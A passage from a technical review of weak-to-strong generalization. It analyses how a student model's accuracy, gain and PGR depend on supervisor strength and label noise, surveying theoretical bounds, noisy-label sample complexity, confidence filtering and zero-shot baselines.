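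The student's gain over its supervisor grows only when the student's accuracy rises by more than the supervisor's. Between the first two supervisors, supervisor accuracy rises by 13 points and student accuracy by 16, so the gain grows. Between the next two, supervisor accuracy rises by 15 points and student accuracy by only 10, so the gain shrinks even though the student improves.

PGR depends on how far each model is from the ceiling. With $s$, $w$ and $c$ for the accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling,

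$$
\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{c-s}{c-w}.
$$

PGR rises when the student's distance to the ceiling shrinks by a larger proportion than the supervisor's. Between the last two supervisors, the supervisor's distance falls 80 percent, from 10 points to 2, and the student's falls 82.5 percent, from 4 points to 0.7. If the last student had scored 89.1 percent instead of 89.3, PGR would have fallen to 0.55 instead of rising.

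A supervisor at 88 percent leaves the student only 2 points to gain before it reaches its ceiling, so the gain must shrink as the supervisor approaches that ceiling, unless the student can exceed it. A peak in the middle is therefore weak evidence that mid-strength supervisors are better at teaching. The peak's location and height would be more informative.

Gain and PGR can even rank two supervisors in the opposite order from the student's error. Li and Cai construct an example with one student and two supervisors whose squared errors are 3.25 and 11.25. The student's error is 4.25 with the better supervisor, which is 1 higher than that supervisor's own error, and 8.25 with the worse one, which is 3 lower. Both gain and PGR are therefore higher with the worse supervisor, even though it produces the worse student.

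### Reasoning with newer open models

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* pairs each student with several supervisors, all from the Qwen2.5 family and already trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Each supervisor wrote one worked solution to every problem in a training set drawn from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The student learned to imitate these solutions, including those with wrong answers. The ceiling is the same student trained by reinforcement learning instead.

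The table shows how the results for one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changed when a supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters replaced one with 0.5 billion. All accuracies are percentages.

| Test | Supervisor | Student | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2 → 59.0 | 52.0 → 71.2 | 19.8 → 12.2 | 0.41 → 0.58 |
| Olympiad problems | 9.8 → 20.7 | 16.3 → 34.8 | 6.5 → 14.1 | 0.20 → 0.65 |
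| Minerva | 9.9 → 21.3 | 26.8 → 37.5 | 16.9 → 16.2 | 0.60 → 0.96 |
| AMC 2023 | 22.5 → 27.5 | 35.0 → 52.5 | 12.5 → 25.0 | 0.36 → 0.83 |

Student accuracy and PGR rose on all four tests. The student's gain over its supervisor fell on MATH, barely changed on Minerva and about doubled on the other two. This pattern fits a gain that peaks at intermediate supervisor strength, since the better supervisor reached about three quarters of the ceiling's score on MATH and roughly half on the other tests. However, two supervisors per student are too few to establish a peak, and AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

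A large gain over the supervisor doesn't guarantee that the training helped. The student scored 60.2 percent on MATH before this training, and learning from the smallest supervisor lowered its score, even though it finished 19.8 points ahead of that supervisor.

Results from the larger Qwen2.5-14B student show that PGR is sensitive to small score differences when the supervisor is strong. On MATH, replacing the 1.5B supervisor with a 7B one raised the student's score from 70.2 to 80.0 percent, reduced its gain over the supervisor from 11.2 points to 2.2, and raised PGR from 0.52 to 0.79. But the 7B supervisor was only 2.8 points below the ceiling, and the paper gives the student's score as 80.0 in one table and 78.8 in another. With the lower score, PGR would have fallen to 0.36.

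On AMC, the same student's 7B supervisor scored 65.0 percent, above the ceiling of 60.0. The student scored 57.5, worse than both, but its PGR was 1.5 because the student's and the ceiling's gains over the supervisor were both negative. The paper's average PGR over five tests rises from 0.47 with the 1.5B supervisor to 0.53 with the 7B supervisor only because of this value. Without AMC, the average falls from 0.43 to 0.28.

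Student accuracy is a safer measure here, and it levels off as the supervisor gets stronger. For a 32B student on MATH, replacing a 1.5B supervisor with a 7B one improved performance by 11.4 percent. Going from 7B to 32B, the same size as the student, added only 0.4 percent.

Removing the solutions with wrong answers also helped more when the supervisor was weaker. It raised the 7B student's MATH score by 17.2 points with the 0.5B supervisor and by 7.8 points with the 1.5B one. The 14B student's score rose by 5.8 points with the 1.5B supervisor and by 0.8 points with the 7B one. This filter requires the correct answers, so someone who has only weak labels can't use it.

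The supervisor's accuracy was a poor guide to its value when supervisors wrote different kinds of solutions. Accuracy measures only the final answer, and a worked solution contains far more than that. A 32B model without reinforcement learning scored 42.5 percent on AMC, compared with 27.5 for the 1.5B reasoning model, but the smaller model produced the better student on all four tests. On MATH, its student scored 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 for the 32B model's student. Among supervisors without reinforcement learning, increasing the size from 1.5B to 32B did not meaningfully improve the student. Even training only on the 1.5B reasoning model's solutions with wrong final answers raised the 7B student's average over five tests from 30.7 to 43.8 percent.

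Model size did not reliably predict scores either. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 0.5B reasoning model scored 31.8 percent and the 1.5B model scored 25.8 percent.

In reinforcement learning, a reward that is sometimes wrong plays the part of a weak label. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested several model families with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards that models generated without using correct answers. Models that generalized kept improving on the training reward for a long time, while models whose reward leveled off quickly had memorized the training problems. Llama-3.2-3B failed in all three settings until the researchers pretrained it further and finetuned it on explicit reasoning. How much noisy supervision hurts a student therefore depends on how well prepared the student is, and a curve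 measured with one student may not apply to another.

### Preferences, pretraining and other recent comparisons

In preference tasks, the supervisor picks the better of two responses. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of responses that differed in harmlessness, with 4,000 examples each for finetuning on correct labels, for weak labels and for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. A fixed student's accuracy rose with the size of its supervisor in both families. These models are small and old, and the largest in each family has only three smaller ones to learn from.

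Tao and Li found instead that a stronger supervisor barely changed the student's performance. Their student was OPT-1.3B. Its supervisors were a smaller model from the same family (OPT-125M), a second copy of OPT-1.3B, and the larger Llama-3-8B, each trained on human preferences. A separate reward model gave the student's responses nearly the same scores with all three supervisors. GPT-4, which the researchers prompted but did not train, was sometimes a worse supervisor than OPT-125M.

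This experiment provides little evidence about weak supervision in the strict sense, since only one supervisor was smaller than the student. But it suggests why better labels might not help much on preference data. OPT-125M mostly agreed with people when one response was clearly better and was uncertain when the two were close. A wrong label for two similar responses does the student little harm. The human labels were also unreliable, since when OPT-125M disagreed with them, its choice was the better response nearly half the time. Its true accuracy was therefore higher than its rate of agreement with people.

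Goel and colleagues paired each of three students, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with four supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiment. This is one of the better designs for comparing supervisors, but their sizes cover a narrow range, and the study was designed to test something else, whether the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student predicted the improvement. A supervisor that makes different mistakes from the student can teach it more than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes. They trained every student with the confidence loss, so these results aren't directly comparable with naive finetuning.

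Supervisor strength has also had an uneven effect in pretraining, where the student learns from another model's predictions of ordinary text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tests a fixed 0.5B student with supervisors of 0.4B, 0.5B, 0.8B and 1.2B parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The 0.4B supervisor helped, and larger ones were not always better. In a longer run on 300 billion tokens, a 3.8B supervisor led to better results on downstream tasks than an 8B one. Most of these supervisors are at least as large as the student, so the results mainly apply to supervisors near or above the student's strength.

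### What the supervisor's error and calibration imply for the student

Yao, Yang and colleagues also prove limits on how far a student can move from its supervisor. Let $d(A,B)$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions, which is zero when their probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With $F^*$ for the true labels, $F_w$ for the supervisor and $F_s$ for the student,

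$$
d(F^*,F_w) - C\sqrt{d(F_w,F_s)} \;\le\; d(F^*,F_s) \;\le\; d(F^*,F_w) + C\sqrt{d(F_w,F_s)},
$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The student's error lies in a band around the supervisor's error, and the width of the band depends on how much the two models disagree. A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but ordinary training pushes the disagreement down.

A better supervisor moves the centre of the band towards zero. The result favours stronger supervisors in that sense, but it doesn't prove that the student must improve. If $C = 1$, for example, the bound allows student errors between 0.4 and 0.8 for a supervisor with an error of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.04. For a supervisor with an error of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.01, it allows errors between 0.4 and 0.6. The second supervisor has a better worst case but the same best case, so the first supervisor's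 student could still be more accurate. The bound also doesn't distinguish between disagreement that corrects errors and disagreement that introduces them.

A second bound concerns calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a two-class task, the result amounts to

$$
\left|\text{ECE}(F_s) - \text{ECE}(F_w)\right| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d(F_w,F_s)}}.
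$$

A student that copies its supervisor closely must therefore copy its calibration, good or bad. But the bound is loose even when the student differs only slightly from its supervisor. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.63 on every example and the student gives 0.70, the divergence is about 0.011, and the bound allows their calibration errors to differ by almost 11 percentage points.

In the experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. The paper explains this U shape as a trade-off in which larger supervisors may be less well calibrated, while their disagreement with the student also changes. Accuracy rose over the same range, so the supervisor that produced the most accurate student did not necessarily produce the best-calibrated one. This could matter if the student later supplies soft labels to another model.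 However, each student had at most three smaller supervisors, so the U shape is based on very few data points.

### Where the measurements are sparse

Nobody has published a dense curve of a single finetuned language model's accuracy as its supervisor's accuracy rises from just above chance to just below the ceiling. Recent experiments typically use two to four supervisors per student. That is enough to tell whether the student does better with a strong supervisor than with a weak one, but not enough to locate a peak in the gain or a sudden change in the slope.

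Burns and colleagues tested the widest range of supervisors, but they chose them by size, so a median over 22 tasks combines results from supervisors with different accuracies.

Evidence is thinnest for the weakest and strongest supervisors. Experimenters have little reason to use supervisors with only 50 to 60 percent accuracy on two-class tasks. Supervisors within a few points of the ceiling are common enough, but the possible gain is often smaller than the measurement error. The 14B student's MATH result is typical. The whole gap between supervisor and ceiling was 2.8 points, and a score near 80 percent on the 500-problem test has a standard error of about 1.8 points. There is more data in the middle of the range, but usually from only one or two supervisors for any given student and task.

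We also have little evidence on whether the curve for full finetuning depends on how the supervisor was weakened. The comparison of restricted features with random flips used simple classifiers on one dataset. A more complete test would use supervisors that are equally accurate but weak for different reasons, such as being small, being larger but trained on little data, or being stopped early in training, and would give the same student an equal number of labels from each. No such experiment exists with human supervisors of different skill either.

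Researchers could vary supervisor strength in much smaller steps by using checkpoints from a small model's pretraining as supervisors. However, neighbouring checkpoints probably share many of their errors, and each one would need its own student training run.

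## Learning from labels barely better than chance

On a two-class task, a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy mislabels 490 of every 1,000 examples. If the errors are random, a student with enough labels can still get close to its ceiling, as it can with any supervisor that is better than chance. Its gain over the supervisor therefore need not vanish as the supervisor approaches chance. The problem is harder when the student can learn to predict the errors, because it can then have too few labels to learn the task well or so many that it learns the errors too.

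### How many labels random errors cost

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) analysed the simplest case. Noise flips each example's correct label with probability $h$, independently of the input and of every other example. The learner must find a rule with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. It doesn't need to be given $h$, because it can estimate the rate from the data as long as $h$ is below one half.

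*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a modern form of the result and credits it to Angluin. The number of labels that is enough is on the order of

$$
\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,(1-2h)^2},
$$

where $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how rich the learner's set of possible rules is. With correct labels, $h$ is zero and the factor $(1-2h)^2$ is 1. Random errors therefore multiply the number of labels by $1/(1-2h)^2$.

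| Supervisor accuracy | Edge over chance | Labels needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 points | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 25 points | 4 times |
| 60% | 10 points | 25 times |
| 55% | 5 points | 100 times |
| 51% | 1 point | 2,500 times |

Halving the edge over chance quadruples the number of labels needed. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so no learning method can avoid this increase, even on a quantum computer.

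A majority vote shows where the square comes from. Suppose $n$ independent labellers, each right 51 percent of the time, label the same example. On average, the correct answer has a lead of $0.01n$ votes over the halfway mark. The vote count has a standard deviation of about $0.5\sqrt{n}$, so the lead grows faster than the random variation. With 2,500 votes, the lead and the standard deviation are both 25, and the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 10,000 votes, the lead is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

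At exactly 50 percent accuracy, the expected lead is zero however many votes are cast, so the majority is no more accurate than a coin toss. Below 50 percent, the majority becomes reliably wrong as votes are added. Reversing the labels would then give the student a reliably correct majority, but this requires knowing that the supervisor is worse than chance.

A weak supervisor is usually a single model that gives the same label each time, so the student has to pool labels from different examples instead. Suppose it is choosing between the correct rule and another rule that gives different answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Only those inputs can tell the rules apart, and a set of $m$ labelled examples contains about $m\varepsilon$ of them. On each one, the weak label agrees with the correct rule with probability $1-h$ and with the other rule with probability $h$. The correct rule's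 expected lead is therefore $m\varepsilon(1-2h)$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m\varepsilon}$ when $h$ is close to one half. For a lead of two standard deviations, the student needs

$$
m \approx \frac{4}{\varepsilon(1-2h)^2}
$$

labels, which depends on $\varepsilon$ and $h$ in the same way as the general formula. If the rules differ on 5 percent of inputs, this is about 2,000 labels from a supervisor at 60 percent and 200,000 from one at 51 percent. A student with many possible rules needs more, because one of the wrong rules may fit the noise by luck. A student whose pretraining has already narrowed the choice needs fewer.

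Pooling across examples also takes slightly fewer labels than collecting enough votes on each example to be sure of its label. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* finds that the numbers of labels the two approaches need differ only by logarithmic factors.

Even with enough labels, training may not find the right rule. Angluin and Laird show that finding it is computationally intractable in general, although they give an efficient algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. Noisier labels can also require more computation. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines efficient learning so that the running time can grow with $1/(1-2h)$.

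### When the error rate depends on the input

Real supervisors err more often on some examples than on others. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* distinguishes a constant error rate from Massart noise, in which the rate varies by input but is always below one half. Pooling similar examples still works with Massart noise, but the inputs with error rates closest to one half require the most labels.

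A weak model may well be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of input. Suppose it is right on 80 percent of one half of the inputs and 30 percent of the other, for an overall accuracy of 55 percent. A student that can tell the halves apart and learns the majority label in each will get all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy will be 50 percent, lower than its supervisor's. When the student can learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors, labels that are better than chance overall do not guarantee that it will outperform the supervisor.

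### A near-perfect student with a supervisor close to guessing

Wu and Sahai (2025) show in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can succeed even when it can represent all of its supervisor's errors. In their setup, the inputs are vectors of Gaussian random numbers. The correct label is the sign of one coordinate, and neither model is told which one. The supervisor trains on $n$ correctly labeled examples, then labels $m = n^u$ new examples for the student, where $u > 1$.

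The student has $n^p$ features, far more than it has examples. A small group of $n^r$ features, including the one that determines the label, has a higher variance than the rest, and $q$ controls how much higher. For a given $p$, a larger $q+r$ makes these features stand out less. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, with their own values $p_w$, $q_w$ and $r_w$.

Both models are linear classifiers with the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly. The student therefore fits the wrong labels too. It has all of its supervisor's features, so it could also imitate the supervisor perfectly on new examples.

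The theorem uses one quantity for each model:

$$
\tau = p + 1 - 2(q+r), \qquad \tau_w = p_w + 1 - 2(q_w+r_w).
$$

If $\tau_w$ is negative and $q_w + r_w > 1$, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50 percent as $n$ grows. The number of weak labels must not be too large, which means that $u$ has to be below both $q+r$ and $\tfrac12(p+1+q+r-q_w-r_w)$. Under these conditions, the student's accuracy approaches 100 percent if

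$$
u > q_w + r_w - \min\{1-r,\ \tau\},
$$

and 50 percent if $u$ is below this threshold.

For example, take $p=3$, $q=1.6$ and $r=0.5$ for the student, and $p_w=1.95$, $q_w=1$ and $r_w=0.5$ for the supervisor. The threshold is then $u=1.7$, and the theorem covers values of $u$ up to 2.1. If the supervisor had 1,000 correct labels, the student would need about $1{,}000^{1.7}$, or 126,000, weak labels to pass from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but only about $1{,}000^{1.2}$, or 4,000, correct ones. With only the supervisor's 1,000 correct labels, the student would also be close to guessing, so in this case many poor labels are more useful than a few good ones. These figures only illustrate the scaling, since the theorem leaves out constant factors and describes what happens as $n$ becomes very large.

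The supervisor in this theorem is always better than chance. Its advantage shrinks as $n$ grows, but the number of weak labels grows fast enough to compensate.

The student's weights are approximately a sum over the $m$ training examples of each input multiplied by its weak label, written as +1 or −1. Because the supervisor is right slightly more than half the time, each example adds a small amount on average along the direction that determines the correct answer. These contributions add up in proportion to $m$, while random variation in the student's weights grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. The supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its own weights, which is spread thinly over a huge number of low-variance directions. The student's features also give the correct direction more variance than most others, which amplifies that direction.

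Wu and Sahai call the part of the correct signal that remains in the student's prediction its "survival" and everything else "contamination". If $\lambda$ is the ratio of survival to contamination, the student's accuracy is

$$
\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan(\lambda).
$$

A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.03 gives 51 percent accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75 percent and a ratio of 10 gives about 97 percent. If the signal grows as the number of labels $m$ and the noise as $\sqrt{m}$, the ratio grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so going from 75 to 97 percent takes 100 times as many labels.

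The weak labels help the student find the important features. Although these features have a higher variance, principal component analysis, the standard way to find high-variance directions, can't recover them from the unlabelled inputs in this setting. The student's success also depends on having better features than its supervisor. Under the theorem, a student with identical features would never succeed with a supervisor that is close to guessing.

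The sudden jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy depends on the assumption that the correct label follows exactly one of the student's high-variance directions. This is rare in practice, and Wu and Sahai expect accuracy to move between intermediate levels instead. In their simulations with $n=50$, the supervisor's accuracy was close to chance, and the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels. They note that training on the supervisor's scores instead of hard labels would change only constant factors.

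### A limit that more labels can't remove

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. They study two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the second is trained. The supervisor has a limited number of units and the best possible weights for them. The student is much wider, has unlimited weak labels and stops training early.

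They measure squared error on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Write $L_w$ for the supervisor's error and $L_s$ for the student's. Whenever the student stops training, its error satisfies

$$
L_s \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_w}-\sqrt{1-L_w}\right)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac34 L_w^2.
$$

The table shows the first of these limits for several supervisors.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Largest possible reduction |
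|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.900 | 0.646 | 0.254 |
| 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The largest possible reduction in error from supervisor to student peaks when the supervisor's error is two thirds. It then falls to zero as the supervisor's error approaches 1, the error of predicting zero, but it falls more slowly than the supervisor's advantage over predicting zero. A supervisor with an error of 0.99 is only 0.01 better than predicting zero, while its student could be about 0.105 better, roughly ten times the supervisor's advantage. The student's error would still be high, at about 0.895.

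Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, doesn't remove the limit either. For a supervisor with an error of 0.99, no student in the chain can have an error below 0.81.

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that, in random-feature networks, weak-to-strong learning can't significantly improve on a supervisor that is only slightly better than chance. They caution that this may not hold for more complex models. Their proof relies on these networks training in such a way that scaling down the student's predictions would never make them fit the supervisor's labels better.

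This result doesn't contradict Wu and Sahai's, because a large squared error is compatible with perfect classification. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.99, and the student's predictions are always 1 percent of the correct values. The student's squared error is $0.99^2$, or 0.98, which is within the limit. Yet every prediction has the right sign, so the student is 100 percent accurate as a classifier. A near-chance supervisor limits the student much more severely on tasks where the size of the prediction matters.

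### Why more labels can help or hurt

In Medvedev and colleagues' model, the student outperforms its supervisor only because its training stops early. The student first learns high-variance patterns, which contain most of the correct signal. If it trains for too long, it also learns the supervisor's errors and ends up exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Wu and Sahai similarly expect their student to start imitating its supervisor once the weak labels far outnumber the features. More labels can therefore both help and hurt the student, and more recent work examines these opposing effects directly.

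In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a linear network supervising a small nonlinear student network. Each input has three patches. Two contain signals that indicate the class, and these signals may be easy or hard to learn. The third is noise. The supervisor learns the easy signals but can't learn the hard ones, so it does no better than guessing on examples with only hard signals.

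The student can still learn the hard signals from examples that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these examples correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns to associate the hard signal with the same label. A supervisor that does no better than chance on one kind of example can therefore still teach the student to classify it, as long as its labels on related examples are good.

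The number of labels determines whether this works. Oh and colleagues prove that, below a certain number, the student memorises noise and its error stays proportional to the share of hard-only examples. Above roughly that number, the student can fit every weak label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new examples almost perfectly. With far more labels, it learns the signals before it memorises any noise, and the proof guarantees near-perfect accuracy only if training stops early.

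A simulation of these cases used a supervisor with 85.1 percent accuracy. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted them all but was no better than its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000 labels, it outperformed its supervisor. With 20,000, it reached near-perfect accuracy early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's wrong labels.

A test on images showed a similar but much less clear pattern. The task was to tell whether two handwritten digits were both even or both odd. The researchers had made some digits very faint and added noise around them. The supervisors averaged about 86 percent accuracy, so they too were far from chance. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points better with 1,000 labels, 2.0 with 1,500, and only 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. The results varied widely over five runs, so only the gain at 1,000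 labels is clearly different from zero.

A student can also avoid learning the supervisor's errors without early stopping. In the first model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor and the student are identical linear regressions, both trained until they fit their data exactly. With $p$ features and $m$ weak labels, the student learns only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace. Once $m$ reaches $p$, it copies the supervisor exactly.

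With fewer labels, the student loses some of the signal and some of the noise. It keeps more of the high-variance directions than the low-variance ones, which helps when noise makes up a larger share of the supervisor's weights in the low-variance directions. If every direction had the same variance, the student would lose signal and noise in equal proportion and never beat its supervisor. In one simulation with 400 features, the student needed about 17 weak labels to beat its supervisor, and the theory shows that its gain is zero again at 400 labels.

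The paper's second model gives the student more features than its supervisor. A student with fewer labels than features can beat its supervisor only within a limited range of label counts. Once the student has more labels than features, adding labels only helps, because the limited number of features already filters out some of the supervisor's errors and extra labels reduce the remaining estimation noise. But the student still needs enough features to capture enough of the correct signal. With too few, it can't beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

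These results are consistent with each other if there is a minimum and a maximum useful number of labels. The student needs the minimum to detect the correct signal, and that number rises as the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance. At the maximum, the student has learned so many of the supervisor's errors that it no longer outperforms the supervisor. If the errors are random, there is no maximum, because they have no pattern for the student to learn. Early stopping, or a student that can't represent the errors, can raise the maximum or remove it.

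As the supervisor gets worse, the useful range may narrow and disappear. Wu and Sahai's theorem shows part of this. In the example above, increasing $q_w+r_w$ from 1.5 to 1.8 makes the supervisor's important features stand out less and raises the threshold from $n^{1.7}$ to $n^{2.0}$ labels, or from 126,000 to a million when $n=1{,}000$. At $q_w+r_w=1.9$, the threshold reaches the largest number of labels that the theorem covers, about two million. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the student can succeed, though it doesn't prove that the student would fail with more labels.

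### Keeping only the most confident labels

A near-chance supervisor may be much better than chance on some examples, and if it is well calibrated, it will be more confident on those. This may be why Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident 5 to 20 percent of labels helped when the supervisor was about 60 percent accurate, but not when it was 70 to 80 percent accurate. They found this on both language tasks and chess.

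The label-count formula suggests an explanation. If errors are random, the value of a set of labels is proportional to the number of labels times the square of their edge over chance. Keeping a fraction $k$ of the labels is worthwhile if

$$
k\,e_k^2 > e^2,
$$

where $e$ is the edge of the full set and $e_k$ is the edge of the labels that remain, both written as fractions. Suppose a supervisor with 60 percent accuracy is right on 85 percent of its most confident tenth. The left side is $0.1 \times 0.35^2$, or about 0.012, and the right side is $0.1^2$, or 0.010. The student does slightly better with a tenth of the labels. For a supervisor at 75 percent, the right side is 0.0625. Even if the most confident tenth were perfect, the left side would be only 0.025, so the student would lose more than half the value of the labels.

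No set of labels can have an edge above 0.5, so keeping a fraction $k$ can't help once $e$ exceeds $0.5\sqrt{k}$. Keeping 20 percent of the labels therefore can't help above a supervisor accuracy of about 72 percent, and keeping 5 percent can't help above about 61 percent. The 72 percent figure is close to where Burns and colleagues found that filtering stopped helping, but the calculation is too simple for this to be strong evidence. It assumes two classes, random errors and a student that gives every label equal weight, whereas chess has many possible moves, and the soft labels in the language tasks already reflect the supervisor's uncertainty about each example.

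Filtering can also change what the student learns. If the supervisor is most confident on easy examples, keeping only its confident labels leaves the student with few hard examples. Burns and colleagues tested this by training chess models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. A filtered set with accurate labels can therefore teach the student the easy part of a task without making it better at the hard part.

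### Vanishing gains with limited and unlimited labels

With a fixed number of labels, the supervisor's edge over chance becomes too small to be useful before it reaches zero. In the earlier example, where the student chooses between the correct rule and one that differs on 5 percent of inputs, the supervisor needs at least the following accuracy to give the correct rule a lead of two standard deviations.

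| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 54.5% |
| 100,000 | 51.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.4% |

Below these levels, the student may still pick the right rule, but increasingly by luck. A student with more rules to choose from would need a better supervisor or more labels. A student that was good at the task before training may outperform a near-chance supervisor even if it learns nothing from the labels.

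With unlimited labels and purely random errors, the student's gain over its supervisor grows as the supervisor approaches chance. A student with a ceiling of 90 percent accuracy can gain almost 30 points over a supervisor at 60 percent and almost 39 over one at 51 percent. The labels contain no information only when the supervisor's accuracy is exactly 50 percent.

If the student can represent the supervisor's errors and trains on unlimited labels until it fits the labels, it copies the supervisor and gains nothing, whether or not the supervisor is near chance. Stopping early can preserve some of the gain. But in Medvedev and colleagues' networks, even with the best stopping time, the reduction in squared error shrinks to zero as the supervisor becomes useless, though accuracy may improve much more.

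A failed experiment with one near-chance supervisor and one set of labels is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a student learns nothing from 10,000 labels that are 52 percent accurate. In the two-rule example it would need about 50,000, so the labels may contain a useful signal that the student can't detect from only 10,000. Repeating the experiment with 100,000 labels would help show whether the student had too few labels or was learning the supervisor's errors. If the errors are mostly random, the student's accuracy should rise. If its accuracy stays near 52 percent while it increasingly agrees with the supervisor on new examples, it is learning the errors.

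## Separating what the supervisor taught from what the student already knew

When a student beats a near-chance supervisor, the supervisor may have contributed little to the result. Pretrained models can often do part of a task before anyone trains them on it, and that ability raises PGR as if it came from the weak labels.

Suppose a student has a zero-shot baseline of 70 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent. With a supervisor at 52 percent, the untrained student already recovers 18 of the 38 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 47 percent. With a supervisor at 72 percent, the same student has a PGR of −2/18, or −11 percent. If training changed nothing, PGR would still make the near-chance supervisor look like a much better teacher.

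With $z$ for the zero-shot baseline, $w$ for the supervisor's accuracy and $c$ for the ceiling, the untrained student's PGR is

$$
\text{PGR}_0 = \frac{z-w}{c-w},
$$

which falls as the supervisor improves. In this example it is 50 percent for a supervisor at chance, 33 percent for one at 60 and zero for one at 70. Prior knowledge therefore inflates PGR most when the supervisor is close to guessing. The formula also applies to any student whose accuracy doesn't depend on the labels. Burns and colleagues saw PGR rise with supervisor size on their language tasks, so the quality of the labels must have mattered there.

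A trained student's accuracy can come from three sources. The first is knowledge that a prompt alone can elicit. The second is knowledge that prompting misses but training on the task can bring out, even with worthless labels, because the student learns what form the answers take or which of its own methods to use. The third is information in the labels about which answers are right, and only this source depends on the supervisor's accuracy.

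### What a prompt can bring out

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their language tasks, at first using only correct labels. They gave each model either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or the instruction and five labelled examples (five-shot). Both prompts worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest models, where five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. The largest students therefore already had much of the knowledge they needed, and a prompt could elicit it.

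Accuracy was lower when the five examples had weak labels instead of correct ones. Small students did badly, but the largest matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. Five labels can hardly teach a task, and if the supervisor is 55 percent accurate, more than two of them will be wrong on average. A large student that does well with such a prompt must be relying mainly on what it learned in pretraining.

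Burns and colleagues suspect that the overlap between these tasks and the pretraining text helps prompting more than finetuning. In their image experiment, by contrast, the DINO networks were pretrained without class labels and had no zero-shot ability, so the classifier had to learn from AlexNet's labels which features went with which class.

The zero-shot baseline also depends on how carefully researchers measure it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported starting accuracies well below the official or standardized figures for the same models. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly measured untrained one. The fixes were ordinary, such as using the right answer format, the recommended sampling temperature and a few examples in the prompt.

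### Chess students that did worse than the untrained model

Weak supervision can also make a model worse. The pretraining data of Burns and colleagues' models included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The puzzles used the same notation, so even without finetuning, a model could attempt one by continuing the game. This zero-shot baseline improved with model size, but the accuracy of students trained by the smallest supervisors did not, so some of those students did worse than the same model without finetuning.

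PGR can be positive even when training makes the student worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 10 percent of puzzles, the untrained student 35 percent, the trained student 25 percent and the ceiling model 60 percent. PGR is (25 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.30, even though training lowered the student's score by 10 points. The Qwen student that got worse at MATH after learning from the smallest supervisor still had a PGR of 0.41.

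### Training without outside labels

A poor zero-shot score doesn't show that the student lacks the knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, finetuned pretrained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$
U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).
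$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its input $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, giving every example the same label could score well.

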